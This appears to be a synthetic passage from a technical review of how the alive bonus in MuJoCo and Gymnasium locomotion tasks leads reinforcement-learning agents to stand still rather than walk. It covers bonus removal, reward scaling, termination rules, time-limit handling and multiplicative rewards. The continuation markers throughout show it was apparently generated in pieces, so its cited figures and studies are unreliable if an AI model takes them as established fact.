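The most direct change is to remove the alive bonus during training. Mania and colleagues subtracted it from every reward in their random search, then scored the trained policies with the default reward. Their best linear policies averaged 11,600 points on Humanoid, 11,389 on Walker2d and 3,909 on Hopper, far more than an agent gets for standing still.

Those are the best results over many settings and three random seeds, so they don't show how reliable the change is. A separate test on Humanoid used 100 seeds, and at least 75 of them reached 6,000 points within 45 minutes on one 48-processor machine. A standing policy cannot score that much. Some of the slower runs produced odd gaits, such as hopping on one leg or walking backwards. On Walker2d, the success rate was only about 20% over 100 seeds.

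With the bonus removed, the search reached 6,000 points on Humanoid only when it also normalized the observations, which means rescaling each observed number using its running mean and standard deviation.

*ClipUp* reports results from training without the bonus for two versions of its method, with 30 runs each. Both versions passed 6,000 points on Humanoid, and in a later test with larger updates, all 30 runs passed that score. The paper does not specify whether the scores include the bonus. With the v5 weights and no costs, 6,000 points require 12 metres of travel if the bonus is included and 72 metres if it isn't, so the policies moved forward in either case.

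None of the three groups that removed the bonus published a comparison of the same method with and without it, so their results don't show how much removal helps.

### A controlled test of the bonus

Reda and colleagues compared alive bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 by training TD3 on PyBullet's Walker2D, using the same ten seeds for each value. They scored every policy without the bonus, so a policy could not gain points just by staying upright.

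The default bonus of 1 clearly worked best. With a bonus of 5, the walker settled into a local optimum where it balanced without ever stepping forward. With no bonus, it had trouble discovering a basic gait and settled into a different local optimum, falling forward.

This is the best direct evidence on the size of the bonus, but it covers only one algorithm, one body and three bonus values. The published curves average over the seeds, so they don't show how many runs stood still. The PyBullet reward also differs from the MuJoCo one, with penalties for unnecessary collisions and for approaching the joint limits. The PyBullet results are therefore not enough to recommend a bonus of 1 for the MuJoCo tasks.

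The same researchers found standing easier to learn, as mentioned earlier, when the policy sets target joint angles. A simple controller converts each target into the torque

τ = −k_p(q − q̄) − k_d q̇

where q is the joint's current angle, q̄ the target, q̇ the joint's velocity, and k_p and k_d fixed constants. The torque works like a damped spring that pulls the joint towards its target, so constant targets can hold the body up, whereas a policy that sets torques directly has to keep correcting them. Walker2D suffered most from this among the tasks they tried.

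They fixed this by varying the starting position. By default, each joint starts within 0.1 radians of zero. For the first 180,000 training steps, they instead drew each starting angle from 30% of the joint's full range, then returned to the default. A likely reason this helps is that one constant set of targets cannot keep the body from falling when it starts in many different postures, but they did not publish a comparison of this controller with and without the varied starts.

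Varied starts can lower returns if they are kept throughout training and testing. In a separate experiment with torque control, training and testing with the 30% range lowered Walker2D's average return only from 2,459 to 2,359, but Hopper's fell from 2,300 to 1,358. If varied starts are used only at the beginning of training, the final policy doesn't have to handle difficult starts.

### Why removal helped random search and hurt TD3

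No experiment has isolated the reason, but it may be that the two methods weigh future rewards differently. Random search compared undiscounted returns over whole episodes, while TD3 used a discount factor of 0.99.

Discounting makes the bonus less harmful. By the earlier calculation, a MuJoCo Walker2d that falls after 100 steps must move at 9 metres per second to earn more than it would by standing still if rewards are undiscounted, but only at 0.58 metres per second with γ = 0.99. Removing the bonus could therefore help random search, which doesn't discount rewards, much more than methods that do.

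Discounting also makes omitting the bonus riskier. Suppose one policy dives forward and falls after 50 steps, while another walks for all 1,000. With no bonus and no costs, the walker has the higher undiscounted return if its speed is more than 5% of the diver's. With γ = 0.99, it needs about 40% of the diver's speed, because most of its forward reward comes too late to count for much. A slow, clumsy walk, which is probably what an agent learns first, can therefore score higher than a dive under random search but lower under TD3, which discounts rewards.

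The studies also used different simulators and kinds of policy, but those differences seem less likely to explain the result. *ClipUp* includes a test on PyBullet's Humanoid with a small neural network and no alive bonus, and the median score passed the official threshold of 3,500. So removing the bonus can work with that simulator and a neural network, at least for a different body.

That test also shortened episodes from 1,000 steps to 200, on the grounds that starting to walk was the hardest part. Shorter episodes would weaken the incentive to stand even if the bonus remained. With undiscounted returns, a MuJoCo Humanoid that falls after 100 steps must move at 36 metres per second to earn more than one that stands for 1,000 steps, but at only 4 metres per second to earn more than one that stands for 200. Because the test changed both the bonus and the episode length, its result doesn't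 separate their effects.

### Changing the bonus or scaling the whole reward

Whether the agent stands still depends on the size of the bonus relative to the forward reward, so a designer can lower the bonus or raise the forward-reward weight. In Humanoid, raising that weight from 1.25 to 6.25 gives the same ratio as cutting the bonus from 5 to 1, but it also makes the control and contact costs less important compared with speed.

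Multiplying the entire reward by a positive constant multiplies every policy's return by the same number, so it changes neither the ranking of policies nor the speed at which moving beats standing. Henderson and colleagues nevertheless found that reward scale affects learning. It can change the size of a training algorithm's updates.

*ClipUp* reports the effect of reward scaling on a simulated lunar lander. With one group of settings for Adam, a common method for setting the size of updates, dividing all rewards by 1,000 reduced the final score to 42% of what the same settings achieved with ranked returns. Other Adam settings were less sensitive to that change, and the paper's own method stayed above 97% at every scale. The experiment bears on reward scaling in general and did not test standing still.

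Multiplying the whole reward by a constant does not affect augmented random search, because the algorithm divides each update by the standard deviation of the returns, which grows by the same factor as the returns. It also does not affect search methods that rank the returns. If an agent trained by either method has learned to stand still, scaling the reward will not make it walk.

### Letting episodes continue after a fall

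In the Gymnasium tasks, the `terminate_when_unhealthy` setting controls whether a fall ends the episode. When it is off, only the 1,000-step limit ends an episode, according to the Farama Foundation's Hopper documentation.

In v5, letting the episode continue after a fall mostly preserves the incentive to stand, because the task still gives the bonus only while the body is within its permitted range. A Humanoid that falls at step 200 and stays down therefore loses the same 4,000 points as before. It can now get up again or earn forward reward by crawling, but it would have to crawl at 4 metres per second to replace the bonus. To remove the incentive, the task would have to give fallen bodies the same bonus, which would rank policies the same way as giving no bonus.

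*Can we hop in general?* compared Gym's Hopper with and without the rule that ends an episode when the agent falls, using 30 seeds. SAC, a widely used algorithm that trains a critic, and ALM, which also learns a model of the task, each got similar returns in both versions. MBPO, another model-learning algorithm, did worse without the rule. The study did not count policies that stand still, so it shows only that some algorithms can learn Hopper without the rule.

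The same study tested DIAYN, an algorithm that receives no task reward and learns behaviours that are easy to tell apart. In earlier work on a Hopper with termination, DIAYN had produced a variety of moving skills. In the DeepMind Control Suite's Hopper, which has no termination, almost every skill ended in a fixed pose within 50 to 100 steps. The bodies and tasks differ, and there was no alive bonus, but the result suggests that ending episodes after a fall can encourage movement by ruling out poses on the ground.

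Another approach is to give every episode a fixed length, as in *seals*, a collection of benchmark tasks for learning algorithms. One reason is that episode length can reveal the goal. The documentation of *imitation*, a library for learning from demonstrations, describes ending an episode when the agent falls as a side-channel of information. It says such a rule is acceptable when the target behaviour, such as solving a Rubik's cube, is much harder than not falling, but that researchers should disclose it. In a walking task, staying upright is a large part of the behaviour, so the rule reveals much more.

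Even when episodes have a fixed length, whether standing still is the better strategy depends on whether a fallen body receives the alive bonus. If the body is instead reset upright after a fall and the episode continues, the agent loses little more than the time it needs to start moving again.

PavelCz (2023), a *seals* developer, wrote that overriding the end-of-episode signal should be seen as creating a different environment. Results from the changed version are therefore not results on the standard task. None of these sources tested whether fixed-length episodes stop the agent from standing still.

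### The v5 correction

The Farama Foundation says that learning became faster once v5 stopped giving the bonus on the step when a body falls. An agent that falls now misses only one more bonus than before, so the change does not remedy standing still and, if anything, makes it slightly more attractive compared with a risky attempt to walk.

The correction matters more for an agent that falls almost immediately. An agent that falls on its tenth timestep gets nine bonuses under the new rule instead of ten, or 10% fewer. This could help an agent learn to balance early in training, but it would not help one that can already balance start walking.

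### Why the time limit is not a fall

An algorithm should also treat reaching the time limit differently from falling. For a Hopper standing ten steps before the limit, the remaining discounted bonuses are worth about 10 points if the algorithm treats the limit as a fall, and about 100 if it estimates the value as though the episode would continue. The agent doesn't observe the time, and the body's posture can be identical to one from the middle of the episode, so treating the limit as a fall gives the critic contradictory values for the same observation.

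Reda and colleagues found that handling the time limit correctly also significantly improved results with TD3, adding to the PPO result from *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. The improvement was largest in Ant and HalfCheetah, where episodes reach the limit more easily. Neither experiment measured standing still. Compared with treating the limit as a fall, correct handling raises the critic's value estimates for both walking and standing. This makes the estimates more accurate but doesn't specifically discourage standing.

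### Multiplying uprightness by speed

The DeepMind Control Suite's hopping task does not use an alive bonus. Its reward multiplies a score for being upright by a score for forward speed, each between 0 and 1. A Hopper that stands still has a high uprightness score but a speed score of zero, so it gets no reward. A Hopper that dives forward gets no more reward once it has fallen. If the scores were added instead, the Hopper would be rewarded for either one alone.

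But an agent may receive almost no reward until it can hop. *Can we hop in general?* describes the reward as effectively sparser than Gym's. SAC solved Gym's Hopper but did poorly on this one, and MBPO and ALM got no reward. Some other recent algorithms reached roughly 500 out of 1,000 points, and the study reports that one of them, TD-MPC2, performed strongly.

Those results don't isolate the effect of multiplication, because the Control Suite's Hopper also has an extra joint and no termination. Standing still earns nothing under a multiplied reward, but no study cited here has tested whether using one in the Gymnasium tasks gets agents that used to stand to walk.

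### Checking whether an agent is standing still

Besides episode lengths and separate reward terms, researchers can record how far the agent travels. A policy that lasts 1,000 steps and ends within a metre of its starting point is standing, or at least not walking. The Farama Foundation's Humanoid task returns the torso's position after every step, although the agent's observations exclude its horizontal position by default.

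Measuring distance also avoids a problem with logs from before v5, which sometimes recorded the contact cost as the control cost.

Video is still useful because distance does not show how the body moved. The Humanoids that Mania and colleagues saw hopping on one leg or walking backwards could pass a distance test. But if the question is only whether an agent is standing still, each seed's distance and episode length are easier to compare than dozens of videos.

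### Alive rewards in 2026

Recent locomotion research still uses rewards for staying upright. Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, trained a simulated rat with augmented random search, the method that had produced agents that stood still in the MuJoCo tasks. They kept an alive reward but gave it a weight of 0.2, against 0.8 for two terms that reward matching a target speed.

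All the reward terms lie between 0 and 1. When the target is to move, a rat that stands still earns 0.2 per step and one that matches the target earns 1. Training episodes last only 100 steps. A rat that falls halfway through and earns nothing afterwards still earns more than one that stands still, as long as it moved at more than a third of the target speed before falling. A Humanoid that falls halfway through its episode would need to move at 4 metres per second to beat standing still, if rewards aren't discounted.

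The rats learned to walk, trot and bound. Their controller had a built-in rhythm modelled on circuits in the spinal cord, which probably made standing less likely whatever the reward. However, the researchers also trained ordinary neural networks with the same search and reward, and those networks kept stepping even when the target speed was zero, the opposite of the problem in Humanoid. The researchers trained each version only once and did not vary the alive weight. Their study therefore shows that random search can work with an alive reward, but not which part of the design made the rats walk.

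Work on physical robots also uses rewards for survival. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained walking policies for humanoid robots, including Boston Dynamics' Atlas. The reward in the first stage combined a survival term with rewards for following recorded human motion and terms that regularize the movement. A robot that stands still while the recorded human walks forward loses tracking reward. The study did not test whether changing the survival term would lead to standing.
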